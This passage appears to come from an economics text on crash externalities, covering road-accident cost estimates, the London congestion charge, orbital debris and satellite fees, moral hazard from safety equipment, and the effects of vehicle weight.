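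For crashes, which of the two readings is right depends on whether the agents' costs include all the harm. If they do, 17% is a fair measure of the agents' loss from self-interest, because the time and effort they save offset most of the extra crash losses in the example. Crash counts alone would exaggerate the problem because they leave out these savings.

The price of anarchy understates the problem if the agents' costs leave out some of the harm. Suppose that each crash in the example also costs a passer-by 100. The two agents behave as before and crash just as often, but the equilibrium now costs 20 in total. The lowest possible total is 12.5, which they would reach if each chose a care level of 0.05, enough to prevent every crash. The price of anarchy therefore rises from 1.17 to 1.6.

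## How large is the externality on roads and in orbit?

Economists have estimated the crash externality on roads from insurance and accident records. They rely on models for orbit, where crashes are few. Both types of study mostly measure the harm from more activity (more driving or more launches), because records seldom show how much care each agent took.

### Why the shares do not add up

Suppose the crash in Edlin and Karaca-Mandic's red-light example does 5,000 of damage to each of the two cars. The average cost is 5,000 per driver. Either driver could have prevented all 10,000 of damage by staying at home, so the marginal cost of each trip is twice the average.

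A court can divide the 10,000 between the two drivers in any proportion, but the shares can't add up to more than 10,000. For both drivers to face the full cost of their trips, they would have to pay 20,000 between them. Vickrey (1970), in *Externalities in Public Facility Use*, accepted this conclusion and proposed that each driver in a collision bear their own damage and pay a penalty equal to the other driver's damage. For insured drivers, this would become a 100% tax on the part of the premium that pays claims.

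Vickrey knew that the rule doesn't fit every crash. A driver who keeps overtaking on blind bends will hit somebody sooner or later, so keeping one victim off the road only delays the accident. But crash records can hide the externality. A car that swerves to avoid another and rolls into a ditch may be recorded as a single-car accident, although the other car caused it and drove away undamaged.

Marginal Revolution's *Should Californians walk more?* (2006) repeats the point about drivers who would have crashed anyway and adds that a trip often benefits the person at the other end. That's true, but a shop can encourage customers to drive to it by offering lower prices or free parking. Strangers who might collide on the way can't bargain with each other like this, so the benefit at the destination needn't cancel the crash externality.

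### From one crash to a whole state

Edlin and Karaca-Mandic extend the argument to all the traffic in a region with a simple equation:

*r* = *c*₁ + *c*₂*D*

Here *r* is a vehicle's expected accident cost per year, and *D* is traffic density, the number of miles driven in the region divided by its lane-miles of road. The constant *c*₁ is the part of the cost that comes from single-vehicle accidents, and *c*₂*D* is the part that comes from two-vehicle collisions, which become more likely as traffic gets denser. The equation assumes that drivers decide independently where to drive, and that two vehicles in the same place crash with a fixed probability.

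If *N* vehicles each drive *m* miles on *L* lane-miles, density is *Nm*/*L*. One more vehicle raises it by *m*/*L*, which raises the accident cost of each of the others by *c*₂*m*/*L*. That is a tiny amount, but *N* vehicles bear it, so the external cost of the extra vehicle is approximately

*N* × *c*₂*m*/*L* = *c*₂*D*

The extra driver's own expected cost from two-car collisions is also *c*₂*D*, so in these collisions each driver imposes the same expected cost on everyone else combined as they bear themselves, just as in the single crash. If some accidents require three cars to be in the same place, *r* gains a term *c*₃*D*² and the external cost rises by 2*c*₃*D*², because each driver then puts two others at risk.

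Economists often express the size of the externality as an *elasticity*, the percentage by which total accident costs rise when driving rises by 1%. An elasticity of 1 means there is no externality, because costs rise in proportion to driving. If the elasticity is above 1, extra driving makes the roads more dangerous for others, and if it is below 1, extra driving makes them safer.

Edlin and Karaca-Mandic first calculate the expected elasticity. Multi-vehicle crashes make up over 70% of accidents in the United States. If 30% of a driver's accidents are single-car and 70% are two-car, with equal damage to every car, the average cost per accident is the damage to one car. The marginal cost is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.7 times that damage, so the elasticity is 1.7. Strictly, the 70% should refer to the accidents a driver is in, not to all accidents. Of 100 accidents, 70 two-car crashes damage 140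 cars and the other 30 damage one car each, so two-car crashes account for 82% of the damage and the elasticity is 1.82.

Vickrey found a somewhat smaller figure in records of California freeways for 1960–62. By comparing stretches of road with different amounts of traffic, he estimated that the marginal accident rate was about 50% above the average, an elasticity of 1.5. But busy roads may differ from quiet ones in other ways. If engineers build busy roads better, or drivers prefer safe roads, the comparison understates the danger that traffic adds.

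### Insurance costs in fifty states

To deal with this problem, Edlin and Karaca-Mandic followed all 50 US states from 1987 to 1995 and asked whether accident costs in a state rose when its own traffic became denser. They measured costs first by the average premium for liability and collision insurance, and then by what insurers paid accident victims, scaled up so that total payouts matched total premiums. Payouts respond to accidents at once, while premiums may lag.

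The regressions include *fixed effects*, which control for lasting differences between states and for changes that affect all states in the same year, such as the spread of air bags. They also adjust for income, hospital costs, alcohol consumption, the share of young men in the population, rain, snow and each state's liability rules.

Official estimates of miles driven contain errors, which tend to hide any link between traffic and accidents. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic therefore used the numbers of registered vehicles and licensed drivers per lane-mile as *instruments*, which are variables that move with traffic but, ideally, affect accidents only through it. Licences and parked cars cause hardly any accidents themselves, so the instruments help to separate real changes in traffic from measurement errors.

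The table gives the estimated cost that one more typical driver imposed on others in 1996, in dollars per year, with standard errors in brackets. The linear model is the equation above. The other two columns add the squared term and measure costs per mile driven.

| State | Average premium | Linear model, insurer costs | Per-mile model, insurer costs | Per-mile model, premiums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
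| North Dakota | 363 | 110 (52) | 10 (41) | −14 (31) |
| Kentucky | 604 | 561 (266) | 581 (302) | 291 (184) |
| California | 744 | 1,725 (817) | 3,239 (1,068) | 2,231 (628) |
| New Jersey | 1,091 | 1,619 (767) | 3,250 (1,065) | 2,273 (639) |

The estimated externality is close to zero in empty states and larger than the driver's own premium in crowded ones. If every state charged drivers for it at the per-mile rates based on insurer costs, the charge would raise $220 billion a year, including $66 billion in California. This calculation ignores the fall in driving that the charge would cause, and it uses the highest California estimate in the table. An earlier version of Edlin and Karaca-Mandic's study highlighted in its abstract the premium-based estimate of $2,231, which would raise about $45 billion in California.

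The margins of error are wide. For the linear model, the 95% range for California runs from about $120 to $3,300. The standard errors in the table come from the 2005 draft, whose introduction gives the standard error for that estimate as 744 instead of 817. This is probably a slip, since 744 is also California's average premium. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic's 2006 article keeps the range of estimates at $1,725 to $3,239. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic (2007) then published a two-page correction, *Erratum*, so the draft's standard errors should be treated as provisional.

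### Are the estimates too high?

The Californian figures imply an elasticity of about 3.3 in the linear model and 5.4 in the per-mile model, far above the expected 1.7. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic consider these elasticities reasonable because they say crashes involve nearly three drivers on average, which would suggest an elasticity of about 3. That average is hard to reconcile with their figure of 30% for single-car accidents, since the remaining accidents would have to involve nearly four cars each. Even an elasticity of 3 would be well below the per-mile model's 5.4.

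Another problem with the linear estimate is that it implies a negative total for all costs other than two-car collisions, including single-car accidents. Its *c*₂ of 0.0019 gives about $1,385 per vehicle at California's density. (Edlin and Karaca-Mandic get $1,725 per driver because the state has more vehicles than licensed drivers.) In their model, this amount, *c*₂*D*, is also what an average vehicle loses in two-car collisions, but the average premium, which covers the other costs too, was only $744.

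The equation therefore can't be literally true of California with this value of *c*₂. Density might also make each encounter more dangerous, for instance because crowded roads tire drivers. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic allow for this by treating the equation as a summary of how risk varies with traffic, whatever the mechanism. Alternatively, the estimate may be too high.

The estimate depends heavily on the instruments. Without them, *c*₂ is 0.00058, and the same calculation gives about $530 per Californian driver instead of $1,725. Statistical tests support using the instruments, and correcting for measurement error should raise the estimate. But both instruments, like density, have lane-miles in the denominator, so they can't correct for errors in measuring lane-miles.

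Measuring costs per vehicle can also bias the estimate in either direction. If people drive more miles, each vehicle has more accidents even without an externality, which would make the estimate too high. If new drivers crowd the roads and existing drivers respond by driving less, each vehicle has fewer accidents than it otherwise would, which would make the estimate too low. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic prefer the per-mile model because it removes both biases, though it also gives the largest figures.

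Insurance, however, covers only part of the harm. A study by the Urban Institute, a research organisation, put the total cost of accidents at over $350 billion a year, while insured costs were about $100 billion. If uninsured harm rises with traffic in the same way as insured harm, the externality in California could be $11,000 per driver per year. That is a large assumption, since uninsured harm includes much of the cost of death and serious injury. When Edlin and Karaca-Mandic analysed the number of accidents and their severity separately, they found no statistically significant externality in either, or in deaths.

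Vickrey had seen a similar contrast between states. States with dense traffic had more claims for injury and property damage per vehicle but fewer deaths per mile. Deaths in single-car accidents fell with density, while deaths in two-car accidents rose. This is one reason to distrust any figure that treats all accidents alike.

### Who pays for another mile

These estimates count only the costs to others and assume that drivers face their own average cost. That assumption fits the decision to buy a car better than the decision to use it, because a motorist who has paid the year's premium pays little or nothing extra for insurance on one more trip. State Farm, the largest American insurer, gave a 15% discount in most states to people who expected to drive less than 7,500 miles a year. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic calculated that these people drove 3,600 miles on average, 72% less than the average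 of 13,000 for everyone else.

A driver deciding whether to make a trip therefore ignores most of their own insured cost as well as the cost to others. *A Framework for Assessing the Marginal External Accident Cost of Road Use* argues that where the external cost is positive, it is largely due to public and private insurance. On this view, insurance exists to relieve people of accident costs, so it cannot also make them take those costs into account. Pricing insurance by the mile would restore some of the incentive to do so.

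But insurance doesn't explain the whole externality. In the red-light example, two uninsured drivers would each lose 5,000 and still ignore the other's 5,000.

Some of the cost also falls on people who aren't driving. Vickrey used a survey of injury accidents in Michigan to estimate who bore the victims' losses nationally. Car insurance and court awards covered 38 to 40%, and the victims themselves bore 48 to 50%. The remaining 11 to 13% came from sources unrelated to cars, such as sick pay and health insurance. After adding the uncompensated losses of pedestrians and cyclists and the cost of courts and hospitals, he estimated the subsidy to motorists at $1 billion or more a year in the 1960s, and perhaps as much as $3 billion.

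### When traffic slows traffic down

An extra car may also make other drivers safer by slowing them down, which makes crashes less severe, and a crowded road may keep them more alert. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic cite a 1953 study by Belmont in which accidents per mile rose with traffic up to 650 vehicles per lane per hour and then fell. They reply that this rate is nearly 6 million vehicles per lane a year, while the densest state in their data had fewer than a million.

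The reply compares a busy hour on one road with the average for a whole state. A million vehicles a year is about 114 an hour, averaged over every lane and every hour, including at night. Some city streets carry far more at rush hour, so congestion could be reducing accidents there even while the state's average rises with traffic.

In February 2003, London began charging drivers £5 a day to enter its centre on weekdays. The charge reduced traffic for a reason unrelated to the safety of particular roads, so it provided a test of the externality. Tang and van Ommeren (2020), in *Accident Externality of Driving*, compared areas inside and outside the charging zone before and after the charge began.

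| | Change due to the charge | Approximate elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −9.4% | |
| Accidents | −6.0% | 0.64 |
| Slight injuries | −7.6% | 0.81 |
| Serious injuries and deaths | +6.5% | −0.65 |

Accidents fell by less than traffic, so the accident rate per vehicle rose. The number of serious injuries and deaths also rose, which Tang and van Ommeren attribute to faster driving on the emptier streets. They estimate that an extra kilometre driven in central London gives other people a safety benefit worth about £0.16.

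The sign of this result depends partly on who bears the losses. An elasticity of 0.64 still means that more driving causes more accidents. Tang and van Ommeren call the effect on others a benefit because they assume each driver bears the average cost of an accident, which exceeds the cost that the extra driving adds. But in central London, many of those hurt are pedestrians and cyclists. If drivers bore only half the cost of accidents, an elasticity of 0.64 would leave others worse off. The finding on serious injuries doesn't depend on who bears the losses, because a negative elasticity means that extra traffic reduces the total number.

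Green, Heywood and Navarro studied the same policy in *Traffic Accidents and the London Congestion Charge* and reached the opposite conclusion. They compared the charging zone with Britain's 20 largest cities outside London from 2000 to 2009. Before the charge, the zone had about 40 more accidents a month than those cities averaged, and afterwards the difference nearly disappeared. Accidents fell by more than traffic did, so the rate per mile also fell. Serious and fatal accidents declined too.

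The two studies may disagree because they compare the zone with different places. Tang and van Ommeren compare it with areas just outside, sometimes using only streets within two kilometres of the boundary so that the traffic is similar on both sides. Green and colleagues found that accidents also fell in the areas just outside the zone. If the charge caused that fall, comparisons with those areas would understate the benefit inside the zone. Comparing London with Birmingham or Manchester avoids this problem, but the estimate may then include the effects of other changes in London, such as the public transport improvements that the charge's revenue helped to fund.

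The mix of traffic also changed. In the first year, the distance driven by cars in the zone fell by 34%, but total vehicle traffic fell by only 12%, because buses, taxis, motorcycles and bicycles covered more miles. Cyclists and motorcyclists are easily hurt, so this shift could increase serious injuries even if no car went faster. Tang and van Ommeren tested for this, in part by looking only at accidents involving vehicles that had to pay, and concluded that it was unlikely to explain their results.

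Tang and van Ommeren's explanation is that emptier streets led to more serious injuries because the remaining drivers chose to go faster. They assume that liability law already gives drivers enough reason to choose a safe speed. If it doesn't, congestion partly makes up for drivers' lack of care by slowing them down. Cameras, speed limits and speed bumps could do the same without the delay of congestion, and Tang and van Ommeren recommend combining these measures with road charges.

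### Other roads and other countries

Tang and van Ommeren report that Romem and Shurtz (2016) studied Israeli roads at the end of the Jewish Sabbath, when traffic rises abruptly for reasons unrelated to road conditions. The elasticity ranged from 0.7 to 2, and an extra driver raised the risk to others only when traffic was heavy after the Sabbath ended.

*Traffic congestion and accident externality* (Saito, Kato and Shimane, 2010) applied Edlin and Karaca-Mandic's method to similar data from Japan. It estimated that an additional driver in Kyoto cost other drivers $248 to $802 a year, compared with $1,725 to $2,432 in California, although traffic density was about the same. The estimates per mile were much closer. Americans drive further, and the cost per driver depends on how far people drive as well as how dangerous each mile is to others.

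The estimates per mile also vary with the method. Parry's *Comparing Alternative Policies to Reduce Traffic Accidents* used crash data to estimate an average external cost of 2.2 to 6.6 cents per mile in the United States, or $220 to $660 a year for someone who drives 10,000 miles. This is close to Edlin and Karaca-Mandic's results for a moderately dense state such as Kentucky, but far below those for California. Parry also found that the cost varied substantially with the driver's age, so a single average charge would be too low for some drivers and too high for others.

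Lorries offer another natural experiment. During the shale gas boom in Pennsylvania, drilling brought a sudden influx of heavy trucks onto certain roads. Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Chu (2017), in *The Accident Externality from Trucking*, found that an extra truck raised the risk of truck accidents and, at an even higher rate, the risk of collisions between cars. The abstract of a later version attributes 2% of all car-on-car collisions to trucks, and Muehlenbachs and colleagues estimate there that one truck driving for a year in a postal district adds $0.48 to each new customer's annual premium. That is small for each customer but would come to $4,800 a year if the district had 10,000 of them. A count of the truck's own crashes would miss most of this harm. (The extra harm that heavy vehicles do when they hit someone is a separate effect.)

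Ride-hailing also put more cars on the road in American cities. Barrios, Hochberg and Yi (2020), in *The Cost of Convenience*, found that its arrival was associated with about 3% more traffic deaths, among pedestrians as well as vehicle occupants. Driving on main roads increased too, as did traffic delays. This suggests that more driving can increase deaths even where congestion gets worse, though ride-hailing also changes who drives and where they stop.

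The evidence for a substantial externality is good on fairly busy roads where traffic still moves freely, and weak in very light traffic. In badly congested cities, even the sign is uncertain. The size is less certain than the sign, since the estimate for one Californian driver ranges from about $530 to more than $3,000 depending on the model.

### Satellites and their debris

A satellite operator also bears only part of the collision risk it creates. Wrecked cars are towed away, but debris in high orbits can remain a danger for centuries. In February 2009, a working American communications satellite, Iridium 33, hit a dead Russian one, Cosmos 2251, leaving about 2,000 fragments large enough to track.

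To see how this enlarges the externality, suppose that two satellites with different owners collide, and that the fragments from each destroy *q* others on average, each of which breaks up in the same way. The total number lost is then 2/(1 − *q*), but each owner counts only its own losses. This simple example ignores the fact that later losses matter less to investors.

| Later losses caused by each destroyed satellite (*q*) | Total satellites lost | Share of the loss that each owner counts |
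|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 25% |

If *q* reaches 1, the formula has no finite answer, because each loss leads to at least one more. This runaway process is called the Kessler syndrome, after Donald Kessler, who described it with Burton Cour-Palais in 1978. Many of the satellites destroyed might belong to companies that didn't exist when the first crash happened.

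Too many launches can waste the value of an orbit long before that. Suppose a satellite costs 100 to build and launch and earns 15 a year, and investors need a 5% yearly return. A satellite covers its costs as long as the yearly risk of losing it is below 10%. If anyone may launch, companies will keep launching until the risk reaches 10% and nobody earns more than the return investors need.

Now suppose that each satellite in orbit adds 0.01 percentage points to every other satellite's yearly collision risk. Free entry then leads to 1,000 satellites. The best number is 500, because each satellite beyond that adds less value than the losses it causes its owner and others.

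| | Satellites | Yearly risk to each | Satellites lost per year | Yearly profit of the whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free entry | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 0 |
| Two companies of equal size | 667 | 6.7% | 44 | 2,222 |
| Optimum | 500 | 5% | 25 | 2,500 |

A yearly fee of 5 per satellite would produce the optimum, because launching would stop being profitable once the risk reached 5%. The fee equals the external cost *c*₂*D* from the road model, with the number of satellites in place of traffic density. At the optimum, an extra satellite adds 0.01 percentage points to the yearly risk for each of 500 others worth 100 each, an expected loss of 5 a year. The example leaves out debris, which would raise the fee.

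Rao, Burgess and Kaffine (2020) estimated such a fee in *Orbital-use fees could more than quadruple the value of the space industry*. Their model combines the physics of debris in low Earth orbit with the decisions of commercial operators, who launch as long as it is profitable and ignore the collision risk they create for one another. They assume that all countries charge the same fee, since operators could otherwise launch from wherever the fee was lowest.

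The optimal fee in their model rises by 14% a year and reaches about $235,000 per satellite per year in 2040. With the fee, the industry's long-run value in 2040 would be around $3 trillion, compared with about $600 billion if nothing changed. These projections depend on how demand for satellites, launch costs and the amount of debris develop over two decades. Nobody has yet charged such a fee, so there is no evidence like London's to check them against.

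Rao and colleagues also found that removing debris can sometimes make the economic damage worse, because cleaner orbits attract more launches. In the example above, if a clean-up halved the risk that each satellite poses to others, companies would launch until there were 2,000 satellites and the risk was back at 10%. The industry would then lose 200 satellites a year instead of 100 and still make no extra profit. Cheaper launches have a similar effect. If the cost of a satellite fell from 100 to 75, companies would keep launching until the risk reached 15%.

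A few companies now run very large fleets of satellites, or constellations, in low Earth orbit, so a model of free entry by many small operators describes it poorly. A company takes into account the risk that its satellites pose to one another, so concentration reduces the externality. With two equal companies in the example, the industry loses 44 satellites a year, compared with 100 under free entry and 25 at the optimum. However, companies with few rivals may charge customers too much or choose wasteful designs. In *Oligopoly competition between satellite constellations will reduce economic welfare from orbit use*, Guyot, Rao and Rouillon (2023) compared competing constellations with those that a public utility would design for the general good, and found that the competing ones produce less economic welfare.

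## What happens when agents are better protected against crashes?

Agents that lose less in a crash have less reason to avoid one, so better protection can lead to more crashes, much as cleaner orbits attract more launches. Economists call this response *moral hazard*, or *offsetting behaviour* because it offsets part of the protection's benefit. Some protection also endangers others even if nobody's behaviour changes. For example, a heavier car protects its driver but does more damage to whatever it hits.

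Suppose both agents in the two-agent example get airbags that halve the loss from a crash, from 100 to 50. Each unit of care now saves an agent half as much as before, so both agents cut their care from 0.02 to 0.01.

| | Chance of a crash | Cost to agent 1 | Cost to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No airbags | 6% | 7 | 7 |
| Both have airbags, care unchanged | 6% | 4 | 4 |
| Both have airbags and take less care | 8% | 4.25 | 4.25 |
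| Only agent 1 has airbags | 7% | 3.75 | 8 |

The airbags leave each agent better off by 2.75 instead of 3. The missing 0.25 is due to the externality. When an agent cuts its own care, it saves 0.75 and adds one percentage point to the chance of a crash, which now raises its expected loss by only 0.50, so it gains 0.25. But the other agent's cut adds another percentage point, which raises the first agent's expected loss by 0.50 and saves it nothing.

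Agents should take somewhat less care once crashes do less harm. With airbags, the best level of care for the two agents together is 0.02 instead of 0.04, which gives a 6% chance of a crash. The agents crash more often than before, but the excess risk falls from four percentage points to two.

An agent without airbags is worse off when the other agent has them. If only agent 1 has airbags, agent 2's cost rises from 7 to 8, because agent 1 is less careful and a crash hurts agent 2 as much as before. Pedestrians are in this position when cars become safer for the people inside.

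In this example agent 2 doesn't react, but real pedestrians may. Pedersen's 2001 paper separates the direct effect of a safety improvement on an agent's care from the indirect effect that comes through the other agent. If their levels of care are substitutes, a pedestrian makes up for some of the driver's lost care by taking more. If they are complements, the pedestrian also becomes less careful, and each one's drop in care further reduces the other's. When an improvement protects both road users directly and their levels of care are substitutes, at most one of them can end up more careful than before.

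### When protection makes everyone worse off

Protection can even raise the costs of the agents it protects. Suppose a crash in the two-agent example cost each agent 250. Both would choose care of 0.05 and never crash, at a cost of 6.25 each. If airbags cut the loss to 200, both would reduce their care to 0.04. The chance of a crash would rise to 2% and each agent's expected cost to 8. Airbags would make the agents better off only if they cut the loss below about 83.

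Hoy and Polborn (2014), in *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities*, give a general condition for this. Each agent's payoff *f* depends on its own care, on the average care *x̄* of everyone else, and on the quality *θ* of the safety technology. A small improvement changes the payoff in equilibrium by

∂*f*/∂*θ* + (∂*f*/∂*x̄*) × (d*x̄*/d*θ*)

The first term is the direct benefit if nobody changes their care, and the second is the effect of everyone else's change in care. The agent's own change doesn't appear because the agent had already chosen the level of care that suited it best, and a small move away from that level barely affects its welfare. The improvement therefore leaves the agent worse off when others cut their care sharply and their care matters a lot to the agent.

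Hoy and Polborn illustrate this with a disease that takes away 10 years of a person's healthy life and a treatment that reduces the loss to 9. They vary how much of a person's risk depends on that person's own precautions and how much on other people's.

| Weight on one's own precautions | Chance of the disease | Gain if nobody changed their precautions | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% to 30% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
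| 98% | 91% to 95.9% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 30% | 10% to 13% | 0.10 | −0.08 |

(The actual gain in the second row corrects an arithmetic slip in the paper, which puts it at 1.12.)

In the first row, the disease becomes 50% more common, yet people gain more than if they had kept up their precautions, because the precautions they dropped were no longer worth the trouble and dropping them harms nobody else. In the last row, the disease becomes only 30% more common, but everyone is worse off. A rise in accidents after a safety improvement is therefore poor evidence that the improvement has failed.

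### Devices that prevent crashes

In this model, airbags always reduce care because they reduce the harm from a crash. Devices that make crashes less likely can increase or reduce care. Hoy and Polborn suggest that better brakes make attention more valuable, because a driver who spots a hazard can do more about it. Rumble strips, which shake a car that drifts off the road, make it less important to be well rested.

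In the two-agent example, suppose that better brakes make each unit of care 25% more effective. If care stayed at 0.02, the chance of a crash would fall from 6% to 5%. But both agents now have more reason to take care, so they raise it to 0.025 and the chance falls to 3.75%. Suppose instead that a device prevents half of all crashes, however careful the agents are. The chance would fall to 3% if they kept up their care, but they halve their care, so the chance falls only to 4%.

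A safety device can encourage one kind of care and discourage another. Better brakes give a driver more reason to pay attention, but they also make driving fast less dangerous. A model with a single measure of care can't show which response is stronger.

Warnings between vehicles raise a similar problem. *Rationality and Behavior Feedback in a Model of Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communication* (2023) shows that sharing more information about hazards can increase social cost when the chance of an accident depends on how people drive. This never occurs in simpler models that fix the chance of an accident in advance. One possible reason is that drivers who expect a warning drive less carefully when they don't receive one.

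Hoy and Polborn also conclude that people spend too much on safety equipment that only reduces their own losses in a crash. A buyer stops when a little more protection is worth just what it costs, so buying slightly less would hardly hurt the buyer but would make them drive more carefully, which benefits others. For equipment that prevents crashes, people buy too little if it encourages care and too much if it discourages care.

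This argument would justify a tax on airbags only under strong assumptions. Buyers must judge their own risk correctly, and the authorities must have no direct way to influence how people drive. If the authorities could ensure the best driving habits, Hoy and Polborn would leave people free to buy as much protection as they liked.

### Hawks and doves

Protection may also change which kind of driver does well. In *Moral Hazard in Traffic Games*, Pedersen (2003) models road users who differ in their attitude to aggression and in how much attention they pay. He calls the aggressive ones hawks and the others doves. He finds that when two hawks meet, both act unsafely and run a high risk of an accident. The share of hawks settles at an evolutionary equilibrium, where neither type does better than the other.

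A simpler game, with invented figures and no role for attention, shows how this works. Two drivers meet where a road narrows, and going first is worth 2. A hawk always goes ahead of a dove. Two doves are equally likely to go first, so each gains 1 on average. Two hawks are also equally likely to go first, but they have a 5% chance of a crash in which each loses 100, so each loses 4 on average.

| | Meets a hawk | Meets a dove |
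|---|---|---|
| **Hawk gains** | −4 | 2 |
| **Dove gains** | 0 | 1 |

If 20% of drivers are hawks, both types gain 0.8 per meeting. Hawks would gain more than other drivers if there were fewer of them, so more drivers would become aggressive. If there were more hawks, they would meet each other too often and gain less than other drivers.

If safer cars halve the loss from a crash to 50, two hawks who meet lose only 1.5 each on average, and the share of hawks rises to 40%. The chance that two hawks meet rises from 4% to 16%, so crashes become four times as common. Each driver's average gain falls from 0.8 to 0.6, even though each crash does half as much harm. As with free entry into orbit, more agents take the risk until it no longer gives a higher average gain than the alternative.

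Further protection would eventually help, because once the harm from a crash falls to 20 or less, every driver is already a hawk, and making crashes less harmful can't create more hawks.

Pedersen concludes that safety improvements are most likely to increase the share of aggressive road users. But in the simple game, an improvement that makes aggression less rewarding reduces that share. If a wider road reduced the value of going first from 2 to 1, the share of hawks would fall from 20% to 10%.

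### Do protected drivers take less care?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers might respond to compulsory safety equipment, such as seat belts, by driving less carefully, and that this could cancel the whole benefit. White (2002), in *The “Arms Race” on American Roads*, notes Peltzman's argument but holds that equipment such as seat belts, airbags and anti-lock brakes tends to reduce fatal crashes.

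When drivers are better protected, they can take less care without cancelling the whole benefit. In the airbag example, crashes rise by a third, but each agent's expected crash loss falls from 6 to 4. It would have fallen to 3 if care had not changed, so taking less care cancels a third of the reduction. Pedestrian deaths are better evidence of changes in drivers' care than deaths in cars, because a seat belt can't protect anyone outside the car. If pedestrian deaths rise when more drivers wear seat belts, and nothing else has changed, the drivers are probably taking less care.

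Comparisons between vehicles give some indirect evidence. Anderson and Auffhammer (2011), in *Pounds that Kill*, cite a 1984 study by Evans in which cars weighing 4,000 pounds had 39% more accidents than cars weighing 2,000 pounds, after allowing for the driver's age. They also cite estimates that light trucks, which include pickups, minivans and sport utility vehicles (SUVs), are 13% to 45% more likely than cars to collide with another vehicle. In White's figures for the late 1990s, SUVs and light trucks had 0.040 crashes per vehicle per year, about 18% more than the 0.034 for cars.

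Reduced care could explain these differences, but so could longer braking distances or a preference for heavy vehicles among careless drivers. Another reason, White suggests, is that people who sit higher above the road feel they are going more slowly.

One of Anderson and Auffhammer's tests provides evidence against the idea that people drive much less carefully in heavy vehicles. If they drove much faster, crashes between two heavy vehicles should be deadlier than crashes between two light ones. But when both vehicles weighed the same, their weight did not predict deaths. The test isn't conclusive, because heavy vehicles might protect their occupants well enough to hide the effect of higher speeds. It also can't show whether drivers of heavy vehicles crash more often, because it measures only the severity of crashes.

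### Heavier vehicles and the harm they shift

A heavy vehicle, unlike an airbag, protects its occupants partly at the expense of the people it hits. In the two-agent example, suppose that a heavier vehicle costs its owner an extra 2 per trip, lowers the owner's loss in a crash from 100 to 50, and raises the other agent's loss from 100 to 150. The table shows each agent's total cost after both have adjusted their care, with agent 1's cost first.

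| | Agent 2 drives a light vehicle | Agent 2 drives a heavy vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 drives a light vehicle** | 7, 7 | 11.25, 5.25 |
| **Agent 1 drives a heavy vehicle** | 5.25, 11.25 | 9, 9 |

Each agent does better with a heavy vehicle whatever the other drives, so both buy one and end up paying 9 instead of 7. They are no safer, because the two changes in weight cancel out. This externality would not show up in crash counts, because the chance of a crash is 6% in all four cases. It stays the same because the agent that faces a smaller loss takes less care and the one that faces a larger loss takes more.

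Anderson and Auffhammer's data suggest that deaths follow this pattern closely. They used police records of 4.8 million vehicles in two-vehicle collisions in eight American states. With controls for the drivers and the circumstances of the crash, an extra 1,000 pounds in one vehicle raised the chance of a death in the other by about 0.10 percentage points and lowered the chance of a death in the first by the same amount. These effects are large, since the average chance was about 0.2%.

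The published version of the study, Anderson and Auffhammer (2014), estimates that the other vehicle's risk of a death rises by 40% to 50%. In their summary for Access Magazine, the researchers note that the Honda Civic has gained 1,000 pounds since 1981.

An extra 1,000 pounds of vehicle weight raised the chance of a serious injury in the other vehicle by 0.7 percentage points and lowered it in the owner's by 0.9. Extra weight therefore seems to prevent some serious injuries overall, while mostly shifting deaths from one vehicle to the other.

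Anderson and Auffhammer compare the result to an arms race, or to a stadium where everyone stands and nobody gets a better view. They expect the main waste to be the money spent on building and running heavier vehicles. Total deaths might change little if every vehicle became lighter.

A mixture of heavy and light vehicles can be more dangerous than a fleet of either kind. In White's example, a town has ten crashes a year. A crash costs $15 between two light vehicles, $10 between two heavy ones and $25 between one of each. The yearly total is $150 when every vehicle is light, $190 when 40% are heavy and $100 when all are heavy. Anderson and Auffhammer found that two heavy vehicles of equal weight were no safer in a collision than two light ones, which casts doubt on the final drop in cost, at least for deaths.

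The example helps explain why studies of average weight disagree. White cites Crandall and Graham (1989), who blamed lighter cars for 2,200 to 3,900 extra deaths over ten years, and Coate and VanderHoff (2001), who argued that more SUVs and light trucks had reduced deaths. She objects that both studies used totals from years when safety equipment was also changing, so the new equipment could have caused some of the effect they attributed to weight.

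In her 2002 paper, White instead examined individual crashes, including those with pedestrians and cyclists, and treated SUVs separately from light trucks. She estimated that replacing all light trucks with cars would prevent 3,695 crashes a year that kill other people but cause 1,435 more that kill the trucks' former occupants, a ratio of 2.6 to 1. Of the crashes prevented, 2,225 would have killed pedestrians or cyclists. For SUVs the ratio was only 0.44 to 1, which would mean they prevent more deaths than they cause, but her sample included only 16 two-vehicle crashes in which an SUV occupant died.

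In the published version, White (2004) puts the ratio for large vehicles at 4.3 or more. She estimates that replacing a million cars with light trucks causes 34 to 93 more deaths a year among people outside the trucks, and she values these deaths at $242 million to $652 million. The range is wide partly because crash records don't show how often each type of vehicle would crash if the drivers were the same.

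That comes to $242 to $652 a year for each truck, or about $2,400 to $6,500 over ten years. Li (2009) estimates in *Traffic Safety and Vehicle Choice* that the accident externality of a light truck is $2,444 over its lifetime, near the bottom of this range. Anderson and Auffhammer's published estimate for all vehicles is $136 billion a year, equivalent to a petrol tax of $0.97 a gallon.

Their estimates measure the effect of weight only after two vehicles have collided, so they leave out any loss of care. The 2011 version of their study found that 1,000 extra pounds raise the risk of a death in the other vehicle by 47% per collision. Evans's figure of 39% for 2,000 pounds implies about 18% more collisions for each 1,000. Combining the two gives a rough estimate that 1,000 extra pounds raise the danger to others by 73% per year of driving. The vehicle imposes the 47% increase on others even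 if its owner drives as carefully as before. Reduced care can explain only part of the rest, because some of the extra collisions come from longer braking distances and from differences in who chooses heavy vehicles.

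## How do crashes compare with other externality problems?

In traffic jams, overfishing and the spread of computer viruses, as in crashes, agents ignore part of the harm that their choices do to others. The problems differ in how much of that harm agents ignore, and in whether persuading one agent to take more care makes the others more careful or less careful.

### Bombs in transferred baggage

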